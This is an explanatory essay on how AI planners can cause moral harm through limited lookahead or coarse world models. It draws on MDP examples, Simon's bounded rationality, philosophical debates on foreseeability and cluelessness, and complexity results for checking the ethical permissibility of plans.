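# Moral errors from limited lookahead and coarse world models in AI decision systems

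## What the two errors are and how they differ from bad values

Many AI systems choose actions by predicting their results. A route planner estimates how long each road will take, a game program tries out moves before it plays one, and a language-model agent (a program in which a language model issues commands to other software) may work out the likely result of a command before issuing it. Such a system can do harm for reasons unrelated to its values. Even if it scores outcomes in a way a decent person would fully endorse, it can choose wrongly because it didn't predict far enough ahead to include the harm, or because its model of the world left out the person who was hurt. The first error is a failure of lookahead, which is the prediction of the results of possible actions before choosing one. The second comes from a coarse model, which omits features of the world or treats different situations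 or people as the same.

Not every machine that acts is open to these errors in the same way. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, borrow a distinction from the writer Gary Drescher. A "situation-action machine" carries rules that pair a stimulus with a response. A "choice machine" has a utility function, which is a numerical score over outcomes, and selects the action with the highest expected score. Shulman and colleagues think rule-followers are too rigid for unfamiliar surroundings, and argue that extremely capable machines would have to sit near the choice-machine end, with values that fully reflect humanity's. That argument puts the weight on getting the values right. But every decision of a choice machine also passes through a forecast, and good values do nothing to repair a bad forecast. (Rules can cause delayed or unnoticed harm too. In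 that case the failure of foresight belongs to whoever wrote the rules.)

### The terms

The standard formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that a given action turns one state into another, and a reward, which is a number for how good each step is. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. To describe moral error with an MDP, we have to treat the reward as moral value, which is a big idealisation, since in most of the technical work the reward is points in a game or progress on a task.

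The horizon, written H, is the number of time steps whose consequences a planner counts. H = 2 means the steps t = 0 and t = 1 and nothing after them. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step counts for less than the one before. If $r_t$ is the reward at step t, the planner's score for a course of action is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives at t = 3 adds only 7.29.

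To estimate the rewards, the planner needs a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the planner acts. The model might be a set of hand-written equations, a simulator, or a neural network trained on past records. A rollout is one simulated sequence of future steps through the model. Planners often add a terminal value at the end of a rollout, an estimate of the value of everything that happens afterwards, so that the future beyond the horizon doesn't count as zero.

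State abstraction groups distinct states of the world into one state of the model. Every usable model does this to some extent, and it is usually harmless. A delivery robot's model, for example, can leave out the colour of the walls. Abstraction becomes a problem when two states in the same group call for different treatment.

Finally, moral regret is the moral value lost by choosing with a limited planner instead of an unlimited one with the same values. Because both planners have the same values, the regret must come from something other than a difference in values.

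### Two invented examples

Suppose an action is worth +2 now, at t = 0, and −5 at t = 3, while doing nothing is worth 0. (This case and the one about rooms below are invented.) Ignoring discounting, a planner with H = 3 adds up steps 0, 1 and 2, gets +2, and acts. With H = 4, the same planner gets −3 and doesn't act. Its values are the same in both runs, and the regret of the shorter planner is 3. Limited lookahead can just as easily make a system too timid. If the action is instead worth −2 now and +5 at t = 3, the planner with H = 3 passes up a good action.

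A low discount factor has the same effect even when the horizon is unlimited. The action's total is then 2 − 5γ³. At γ = 0.9 the total is about −1.65, so the planner does not act. At γ = 0.7 it is about +0.29, so the planner acts. Whether a planner with γ = 0.7 is short-sighted or has bad values depends on why its designers chose that number. If they believe that harm three steps away matters about a third as much as harm now, they have expressed a value, possibly a bad one. If they picked 0.7 to keep the computation manageable, they have in effect shortened the horizon.

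For the coarse model, imagine a robot that goes through a building releasing a disinfectant which is dangerous to breathe. One room in a hundred has somebody in it. Treating an empty room is worth +1, treating an occupied one is worth −50, and leaving a room alone is worth 0. The robot's model has a single state, "room", for both kinds. Its estimate of the value of acting is therefore

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-50) = +0.49$$

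which is better than 0, so it always acts. Over a thousand rooms it collects 490 points and harms the occupants of ten of them. A model that told the rooms apart would treat the 990 empty ones, earn 0.99 per room on average, and harm nobody.

The error is averaging two kinds of room that should be evaluated separately. The average is calculated correctly, and it includes the −50, so the values aren't at fault. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because the two kinds of room stay merged at every step of the rollout. As with the horizon error, this one can also make the robot too cautious. If the harm is −100 instead of −50, the merged estimate drops to −0.01 and the robot never acts. This spares the people in the ten occupied rooms but forgoes the benefit of acting in the other 990.

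Something close to the rooms case has happened in a home. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, having mistaken it for dust. The robot put hair and dust in the same category, for which suction was the right action.

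Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, built a small model in which either short lookahead or a coarse world model leads to a worse decision. A moderator of an online network must decide whom to sanction. The five users are two extremists, two moderates, and a connector through whom polarization passes between them. A sanction lowers a user's polarization at once but leaves resentment, which fades slowly and spreads along that user's links. Scores are negative because they penalize polarization and disagreement, and a score nearer zero is better. Over the first three steps, sanctioning the connector along with the extremists scores best, at −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning the extremists alone. Sanctioning the extremists alone scores better over eleven steps, at −0.581 against −0.715, and over the whole future, at −0.634 against −0.955. A planner that looks only three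 steps ahead therefore sanctions the connector too, and loses about 0.32 over the whole future. A planner whose model lumps the extremists and the connector together as one unit loses the same 0.32 however far ahead it looks, because it must treat all three alike and so cannot sanction the extremists alone.

Kanwal and colleagues assumed that the planner's values and its knowledge of cause and effect were both perfect, and that it found the best plan its limits allowed. So the loss can only come from the horizon or the lumping. They also picked the numbers, so the model proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

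### Four sources of a bad outcome

When a system of this kind does harm, there are four places to look. The disinfecting robot will do for all of them.

1. Wrong values. The robot distinguishes the rooms and correctly predicts the injury, but its reward function gives +1 for a treated room and nothing for an injured person.
2. Too short a horizon. The fumes take three hours to injure anyone, and the robot counts two one-hour steps.
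3. Too coarse a model. Empty and occupied rooms are the same state.
4. Bad luck. The values are right, the horizon is long enough, and the robot checked the room with the best means anyone has, which put the chance of an occupant at one in a million. Somebody was in there.

A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what change would have altered the choice. If correcting the reward would have altered it, the fault was in the values. If a few more steps of lookahead would have altered it, the fault was in the horizon. If splitting a merged state or adding a missing feature would have altered it, the fault was in the world model. If none of these changes would have made the robot hold back, and acting was the best bet, the outcome was bad luck. The test doesn't always identify a single cause, because sometimes only two changes together would have altered the choice. For example, if the moderator's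 model had no representation of resentment, a longer horizon alone would not have revealed the backlash.

Two of the distinctions are blurry, and one is between bad luck and a coarse model. If the robot knows only that 1% of rooms are occupied, always acting is its best policy, and each injury looks like bad luck in a reasonable gamble. Calling the injury the result of an error assumes that the robot or its designers could have distinguished occupied rooms from empty ones, perhaps by having the robot knock. Philosophers disagree about whether harm that nobody could have foreseen counts as wrongdoing.

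The border between the model and the values is also blurry, and side effects fall on it. A side effect is a change that an action causes but that the system's objective or model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that side effects can occur even when a system's objective matches what its user wants. In one convincing example, self-driving cars in Boston, programmed to avoid obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and wouldn't move. The goal was right, but the cars lacked the information that they could startle the birds by edging forward, which engineers later added.

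Their other driving example is harder to classify. A car that minimises travel time goes through a puddle at speed and drenches a pedestrian. They attribute this to the limited scope of the model, which doesn't account for the undesirability of splashing people. But undesirability is a matter of value. A better model would fix the problem if the objective already penalised drenching people and the model left out puddles, but not if the model predicted the splash perfectly and the objective counted only travel time. A bystander couldn't tell which was at fault, because the car would behave the same way in both cases.

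### Where the subject comes from

The general idea is much older than AI safety. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) objected to the textbook "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant, has a stable ordering of preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. He pointed out that this scheme leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He wanted a theory of choice that assumed only the information and computing power that creatures actually have. Economists and psychologists now call this bounded rationality, though Simon used the word "limited" in the article.

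Both errors are recognisable in Simon's account, though he wrote about business firms and chess players and did not mention morals. The coarse model appears in his proposal that a chooser may deliberately simplify its picture of a situation to bring it within its computing capacity. He thought the gaps between the simplified picture and reality explain a good deal of how organisations behave. Chess illustrates the need to simplify. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he reduced two such searches to fewer than 100 lines of play each.

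To illustrate the horizon, Simon imagined a chess game that pays out every ten moves according to the pieces left on the board. A player could plan up to some horizon and add in the "goodness" of the position reached there, which is now called the terminal value. Simon noted that computing this goodness exactly would mean carrying the strategy past the horizon, which is the work the horizon was meant to avoid. He added that discounting softens the problem because it makes errors in the estimate matter less. That is fine for valuing a machine tool, but when an injury lies beyond the horizon, discounting gives less weight to the injury as well as to the error.

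The moral side comes from machine ethics, a field that Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, describe as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical dilemmas they might encounter. Much of the field's early work was on the principles themselves, with researchers encoding duties in formal logic or training networks on moral cases. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* objects that the proposed systems all assume the robot already has the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. If the robot gets that fact wrong, it will do the wrong thing even if its ethical reasoning is flawless.

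Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of the machines, and the complexity of the world. Very roughly, the last two reasons are what cause limited lookahead and coarse world models. The first is a problem about values, which better prediction cannot solve. Brundage also held that even a full technical solution would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes, which is a reason not to treat better forecasting as sufficient.

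### What kinds of evidence there are

Philosophical argument can settle, or at least clarify, what should count as a moral error when the outcome was unforeseen, but it can't show how often machines make such errors. Formal results can show that exact prediction is infeasible for a whole class of problems, or set an upper bound on how much worse decisions get when a system plans only a short way ahead. These results hold for any system that meets their assumptions, but people often neglect to check whether a given robot or trading program does.

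Experiments on planning methods are the best place to isolate a cause, because a researcher can lengthen the horizon while holding the model fixed, or degrade the model while holding the horizon fixed. But these experiments nearly always measure task reward. To draw a moral conclusion from them, one must assume that planning would go wrong in the same way when people's interests are at stake instead of points. That is plausible for the mechanics of prediction but much less certain for the size of the effect. Ethical planners and robots do include moral terms in the objective, but usually in small settings where the designers wrote the moral values by hand. They show that a mechanism can work but give little evidence about whether it would still work in a messy environment. In simulations of social policy, such as lending, researchers can follow a decision through many rounds and see who ends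 up worse off, but the results depend on whether the assumed dynamics are accurate.

Work with language-model agents is closer to current systems. Researchers can compare an agent that predicts before acting with one that doesn't, mostly by counting completed tasks or broken rules. The lookahead horizon and the world model are hard to vary separately, because the same network often supplies both the prediction and the choice. Only records of deployed systems include actual injuries, denied treatment and lost data, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. An accident report may establish what the machine did and when, but not whether a longer horizon, a finer model or a different objective would have prevented the accident, because nobody repeated the events with just one of these changed.

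## Philosophical arguments: when an unforeseen bad outcome is a moral error

Whether the disinfecting robot does wrong when it injures the one-in-a-million occupant depends on whether we judge the act by its outcome or by the evidence available beforehand. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what the agent has reason to believe at the time. If a person has every reason to think an act will save a life, but it kills someone, the act is subjectively right and objectively wrong.

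The words "reason to believe" matter because some philosophers define subjective rightness by what the agent actually believes, while Parfit used what the agent ought to believe, so that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. The difference is large for machines. A robot whose model has a single state for all rooms "believes", so far as it believes anything, that each room has a 1% chance of an occupant. It might act rightly every time under the actual-belief definition, but under Parfit's it matters whether the robot had a heat sensor whose readings the model discarded.

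The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences) has four cases that show how fine the differences between the standards can be.

| Person | What happens | Wrong if foreseen results count? | Wrong if reasonably foreseeable results count? | Wrong if objectively likely results count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes | No | No | No |
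| Bob | Feeds his children rotten meat, having failed to notice the rot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | Notices the rot and serves the meat anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don | Feeds it to his sister, not knowing that rotten meat makes people ill | No | No | Yes |

If actual results count, all four act wrongly, though some who hold that view call Alice's act "blameless wrongdoing".

Alice is like the robot with the one-in-a-million occupant, and Carol's fault is closest to bad values. Bob resembles a planner that could have looked a few steps further ahead, or a model that discarded a reading it had. Don resembles a planner whose model has no feature for the harm. Errors from limited lookahead and coarse modelling therefore mostly resemble Bob's and Don's cases, where the standards give different verdicts.

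### Jackson's drug case

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case, built on a structure that Donald Regan had used in 1980, in which the best choice on the evidence is certain not to be the objectively best one. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets it out with numbers from Michael Zimmerman. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will partially cure him. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and her evidence gives her no way to tell which. With no drug he becomes permanently incurable. Zimmerman puts a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40, permanent illness at 0 and death at −100. The expected value of A, and equally of C, is

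$$0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -25$$

Jill should prescribe B because it is certain to yield a value of 40. But she knows that B is not objectively best, because either A or C is the cure, and the cure would yield 50.

Choosing whatever is most likely to be objectively right is a mistake here because it ignores how bad a wrong guess could be. Under that rule, Jill would prescribe A or C, each of which has a one-half probability of being right, and never B, which has none. Compared with a doctor who knows everything, Jill always loses 10 by prescribing B. By prescribing A, she loses nothing half the time and 150 the other half, which averages 75. Parfit made the same point with ten trapped miners. Closing one of two floodgates saves all ten if they are in the shaft it protects and none if they aren't, while closing a third gate saves nine for certain. If the miners are equally likely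 to be in either shaft, we ought to close the third gate, even though we know that doing so is objectively wrong.

The drug case also shows that the definition of moral regret is ambiguous, because its unlimited planner could have unlimited knowledge or only unlimited ability to reason from the evidence. Jill's regret is 10 compared with a planner that knows which drug is which, but 0 compared with one that has only her evidence. Comparing a machine with an equally informed planner is the fairer way to judge its choice, since this counts only what the machine lost by using its evidence badly. In Kanwal and colleagues' moderator model, the two comparisons give the same answer because the planner knows cause and effect perfectly. The 10 is still useful as the most it would be worth paying for a test that identifies the cure. If such a test costs 1 and Jill doesn't order it, she has made a mistake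 even though B was the best drug to choose on her evidence.

Zimmerman drew a stronger conclusion from the case. He argued that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. Jill would conscientiously prescribe B, so B can't be wrong, and her real obligation must be to choose the option with the greatest expected value. Smith replied with a case about another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments, and he has no probabilities for any outcome. The worst result is −30 if he does nothing, and −110 and −160 for the two treatments. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the worst results. Harry would then be doing what he knows is wrong by Zimmerman's standard, so Zimmerman's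 argument against the objective standard would also rule out his own.

The verdict on Harry is much less obvious than the one on Jill. In a footnote, Smith gives probabilities that the colleague might have had in mind. With those probabilities, doing nothing has an expected value of −24 and one of the treatments has +7, so Harry's caution would lose 31, and a conscientious doctor would surely go back and ask for the figures. But Smith is right that an agent may lack the information or the time to work out an expected value. A planner with a finite horizon and no terminal value is in the same position for everything past its horizon.

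### Consequences beyond any horizon

James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), argued that nobody can foresee nearly all of an act's consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) lay out the steps of his argument. Some actions are identity-affecting, meaning they alter which people come to exist. Such actions normally have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most morally significant actions are clearly identity-affecting, and a great many trivial actions help to cause identity-affecting ones.

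*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) shows how a small act can have lasting, unforeseeable consequences. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which child. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a consequence of your stopping. If an act's rightness depends on the total value of its consequences over all time, a planner that stops at H steps counts only a small part of that total, and its sum may be no guide to the whole.

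One reply is that an action's effects fade over time. J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, and G. E. Moore had suggested something similar, more cautiously, in 1903. If that were true, designers could set H at the point where the differences between the options have become negligible. Unlike discounting, this would be a claim about the actual size of late harms. Greaves finds it implausible that effects fade, because the number of people whose identity depends on an action is likely to grow with each generation. The claim may well hold inside a bounded task, such as a game that ends, but it's hard to defend for an act that changes people's lives.

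Greaves argues that we can't count on large unforeseeable effects to cancel out. Their sum behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. As an invented example, suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal chance. The sum of the unforeseeable effects will be about 80 away from zero on average, and about 46% of the time it will be a loss larger than the benefit. A planner that counts only the foreseeable benefit will therefore identify the objectively better act only slightly more often than chance. Greaves accepts this, and holds that nobody can ever be much more than 50% confident which of two acts is objectively better.

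But those 10,000 effects have an expected value of zero, so the act's expected value is still 10. Greaves gives this reply to Lenman for what she calls simple cases. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and the foreseeable effects determine which act is subjectively better.

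Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the rule contradicts itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, it assigns "red" a probability of one half when the options are red and not red, but a much lower probability when the options are all the possible colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted rule. Doctors need some version of it to interpret a medical trial, as does anyone who gives even odds on an unfamiliar coin, and it seems just as safe to apply it to mirror-image stories about the far future. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted rule.

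Under Greaves's reply, a planner can stop at H steps without losing expected value only if H covers every effect that the evidence connects with one action more than another. She counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. Fumes that injure people after three hours are foreseeable in this sense, so the reply doesn't excuse a robot that counts only two hours. It also doesn't excuse a coarse model that has merged the states in which the effects differ.

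Greaves thinks cancelling fails in complex cases, where there are reasons to expect either action to have the better long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. The standard calculation counts deaths averted among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and informed people disagree about how large this effect is and whether it is good or bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it's underpopulated, and we shouldn't assign each side 50% just because the arguments are inconclusive.

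Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person has a set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose the near benefit of an act is +10, and the later effects come to −30 on one reasonable estimate and +20 on another. The total is then either −20 or +30, against 0 for doing nothing. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so both acting and not acting are permissible. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one estimate, so it forbids both. The rule Greaves finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether either is permissible. A planner that stops after the near benefit avoids the problem by setting the later effects to exactly 0, a figure that neither estimate supports. A longer horizon wouldn't settle the question either, because the extra steps would come from a model that already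 assumes one of the disputed estimates.

It isn't clear how worried to be about cluelessness. Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to go to war has the same structure, and most people make such choices without paralysis. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) is more optimistic than Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. This is encouraging for a designer, who chooses a policy for many occasions. But *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the line between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. Feldman had already argued that moving to expected value doesn't make utilitarianism practical. Greaves replies that he assumed we must estimate the expected value of each act, when we need only the difference between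 two. Planners can also estimate just the difference, because anything that happens identically under both actions cancels out.

A more radical response is to stop counting distant effects as consequences at all. Hajek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* considers a retreat to short-term consequences as one of three possible ways to rescue objective consequentialism. The Stanford entry sketches a "proximate consequentialism" that borrows the legal idea of proximate cause. If you give a friend steak knives and their pattern unforeseeably reminds her of something that drives her to stab her husband, the law would attribute his death to her. This cut-off depends on the causal chain rather than elapsed time, so the three-hour fumes would still count. However, it would exclude much of the harm that passes through other people's free choices. A moderator whose sanctions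 provoke users into polarizing each other might escape responsibility for most of the backlash, which seems far too generous when the backlash was predictable.

### Judging an act and deciding what to do

Most consequentialists never thought that people should add up all the consequences before acting. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. The Stanford entry credits this distinction to a 1971 paper by Eugene Bales and finds the idea already in Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. The laws of physics determine where a golf ball goes, but a golfer who tried to solve the equations before each shot would play badly. Similarly, maximising value could be the correct criterion even if following simple rules is the better procedure.

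In 1984, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who aims at a life with the best consequences and, for that reason, doesn't always deliberate by calculating them. R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level people follow sound general principles, and at the critical level, with more time and information, they work out which principles to follow. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* likewise argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

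A hypothetical software agent may delete old files whenever it predicts no harm. Deletion is worth 1 when the prediction is correct and −50 when it is wrong, because somebody loses work. If the agent is right 95% of the time, each deletion is worth an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55. A rule against deleting without permission would do better, even though the agent forecasts +1 each time. The rule protects people from bad forecasts that the agent cannot recognise as bad, which is why designers build such rules into software as constraints.

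Hooker warns that it can be problematic to prescribe rules as a decision procedure while giving them no place in the criterion of rightness. In the 95% of cases where deletion would have been harmless, an agent that follows the rule does the objectively worse thing, and an act-consequentialist has to say so. That seems tolerable once we judge the procedure separately from the single act, because one good or bad result doesn't settle whether the procedure was sound or reckless.

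### Professor Procrastinate

The future also includes the planner's own later choices, which the discussion so far has left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the standard case, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, somebody else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees and never does the review, the student gets no job. The professor is able to do the review but would not do it after agreeing.

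Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available. Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to decline, because of what would actually follow from agreeing. They discuss an odd consequence of their view in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). The view implies that the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, although nobody can do both. They reply that the professor can still do everything required, because if the professor did say yes and write, the reason for saying no, which is that the professor wouldn't write, would no longer hold.

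Possibilists object that actualism excuses people from their duties because of their own bad character. Timmerman describes a compromise that includes a "practical ought", which takes the agent's failings into account. In this practical sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong thing now to avoid doing something worse later.

Machines can have Procrastinate's problem without any weakness of will, and the encyclopedia notes that ignorance or incapacity can produce the same structure. Suppose a robot plans with H = 4 when idle and H = 2 when busy. At t = 0, while idle, it can accept a job worth −3 at t = 1 and +10 at t = 3. If it accepts and then drops the job, somebody who relied on it loses 5 at t = 3. Declining is worth 0. The robot assumes that it will take the best action later, so it values accepting at +7 and accepts. At t = 1 it is busy and counts only t = 1 and t = 2, where working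 scores −3 and dropping the job scores 0. So it drops the job, and the result is −5. Its values never changed, and it looked far enough ahead at t = 0, but its world model wrongly predicted that it would finish the job.

The actualists seem right on the practical question. A planner should predict its later choices using the procedure that will actually be running, and decline a job if that procedure would later drop it. The possibilists' complaint still applies to whoever gave the busy robot a horizon of 2 when they could have given it 4.

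### When somebody else chose the horizon

The robot can't lengthen its own horizon. If it picks the best action over a horizon of two steps (H = 2), it has followed its procedure perfectly. We can still call the choice objectively wrong, but Parfit ties blame to subjective wrongness, and the designer is usually the one with reason to believe something different. Choosing a horizon is itself an act with foreseeable consequences. The Stanford entry's defence of consequentialism as a way to choose among decision procedures applies to that choice.

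A designer who chose a two-hour horizon even though the disinfectant's label warns of injury after three hours is in Bob's position. If nobody could have known about the delay, the designer is in Alice's position. A designer who tested longer horizons and found that they did more harm overall, because the extra predictions were bad, is more like Jill. The short horizon is the right choice on the evidence, even though some people will suffer harm that a perfect planner would have prevented.

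Responsibility is harder to assign when different teams make the two errors. Suppose one team sets the moderator's horizon, another decides what its model represents, and the moderator can foresee the backlash only with both a longer horizon and a finer model. Leaving both alone is worth 0, changing both is worth 10, and changing only one is worth −1, because it costs money and achieves nothing. This has the same structure as a puzzle from Regan that Parfit discusses. If the other team changes nothing, each team does best by changing nothing too, so each acts rightly as an individual team. Parfit suggested that consequentialists could add that the teams together act wrongly, since together they had a better option. He also held that only individuals can deserve blame, which would leave nobody to blame if each person's choice was reasonable.

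He thought the puzzle mostly disappears for subjective rightness, where each party has to predict what the other will do. With these numbers, a team should make its change if it thinks the other team has more than a one-in-twelve chance of doing the same. Two teams in the same company can also talk to each other, so it is a poor excuse for one to say that the other hadn't changed anything.

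## Formal results: why full prediction is out of reach and what cutting it short costs

Designers usually can't avoid these two errors by giving every planner an unlimited horizon and a complete model of the world. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, explains why.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. If the taste of an ingredient didn't depend on what else was in the bowl, you could try each one once and take those you liked, so 1,000 ingredients would need 1,000 tastings. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious alone and revolting together, so to be sure of the best salad you have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years at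 one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days, but 60 would take more than 36 years. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years for the last figure.) Actions can interact in the same way. A cleaning robot can safely use bleach or ammonia alone, but using both in one room produces a toxic gas.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n. Considering every salad isn't such a method, because each new ingredient doubles the work. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", although finding that evidence may take a very long time. The salad problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer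 can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. It contains NP and probably much more, and its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems are not tractable, though nobody has proved it. Undecidable problems are even harder, because no program can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs.

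### Checking whether a plan is permissible

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, made an early attempt to apply computational complexity theory to ethics. For each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology (the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences), Reynolds wrote a condition that an action must satisfy and asked how long a computer would need to check it. The condition for hedonism was the easiest to check. Those for consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes, and according to Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, both need exponential time in the worst case. On that result, a machine can't avoid exponential worst-case time by following duties instead of predicting consequences.

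*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) evaluates whole plans, because a machine that judged each action separately could never accept a small loss now that was necessary for a large benefit later. A designer gives a moral value to every action and to every fact, such as "the man is dead". The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end. Given a finished plan, the computer must determine whether a particular ethical principle permits it.

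| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Tractable |
| Do no harm | Every harm at the end would remain whichever of its actions the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm at the end is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the outcome is good overall | co-NP-complete |
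| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any of the harms that remain | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |

For deontology, the computer only looks up the value of each action, so a plan of 30 actions takes 30 look-ups. Checking the do-no-harm principle is much harder because a harm can have more than one sufficient cause. If two steps of a plan each release enough gas to injure someone, leaving out one step doesn't prevent the injury, so the computer has to leave out both to find that the plan caused it. In the worst case, it must try every subset of the 30 actions, which is again about 1.07 billion. The label "co-NP" means that the evidence for a "no", meaning that the plan violates the principle, is quick to check. That evidence consists of the harm and a set of actions whose omission would prevent it, while showing that the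 plan complies requires ruling out every such set.

Utilitarianism and Asimov's law also require the computer to consider actions that aren't in the plan. Lindner and colleagues proved the utilitarian result by converting any planning problem into a moral one. They added two actions, each producing a separate good worth 1. The first is always available, and the second is available only after the agent has reached the goal of the original problem. A plan consisting of just the first action is then permissible if and only if the original goal is unreachable. A program that could quickly check such plans could therefore quickly determine whether any planning problem has a solution, so checking a plan by strict utilitarian standards is about as hard as making one.

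Stenseke and Balkenius say that the two sets of results conflict, and take this as a sign that the subject is poorly understood. At least part of the conflict probably comes from the definitions. Deontology is computationally easy in Lindner and colleagues' framework because the designer has already labelled every action, and the label doesn't change with the circumstances. The disinfecting robot's "treat room" would have the same value whether or not the room was occupied. If the duty is instead "do not injure anyone", the robot has to predict whether treating the room will injure somebody, which removes most of the computational advantage.

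The model also evaluates only the final state, so it permits a plan that hurts a patient at step 3 if the patient has recovered by the end, unless the designer adds a permanent fact that records the injury. The final state must also come late enough to include the harm. In the paper's version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one. The bystander acts at time 0, the tram enters one of the two tracks at time 1, and it hits whoever is there at time 2. If the check stopped at time 1, everyone would still be alive whatever the bystander did.

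### Prediction is hard as well

Stenseke's survey starts from an agent with a perfect oracle, which it can query to learn how good the result of any action or plan would be. If the agent may perform only one action, it checks each of its n options and takes the best. If it may combine actions, four options allow 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters. Ten options allow 1,023, or nearly 9.9 million if the order matters. A short horizon is attractive because it reduces this number: if the agent considers plans of at most two actions, ten options allow only 100 ordered plans.

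Real agents have no oracle and must predict results themselves. One standard tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. Working out the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. The calculation is fast in some simpler networks, such as a single chain in which each event depends only on the one before. But Stenseke warns that nothing guarantees that the simpler network matches the real causes. A designer who removes arrows to speed up the prediction may remove one that leads to an injured person.

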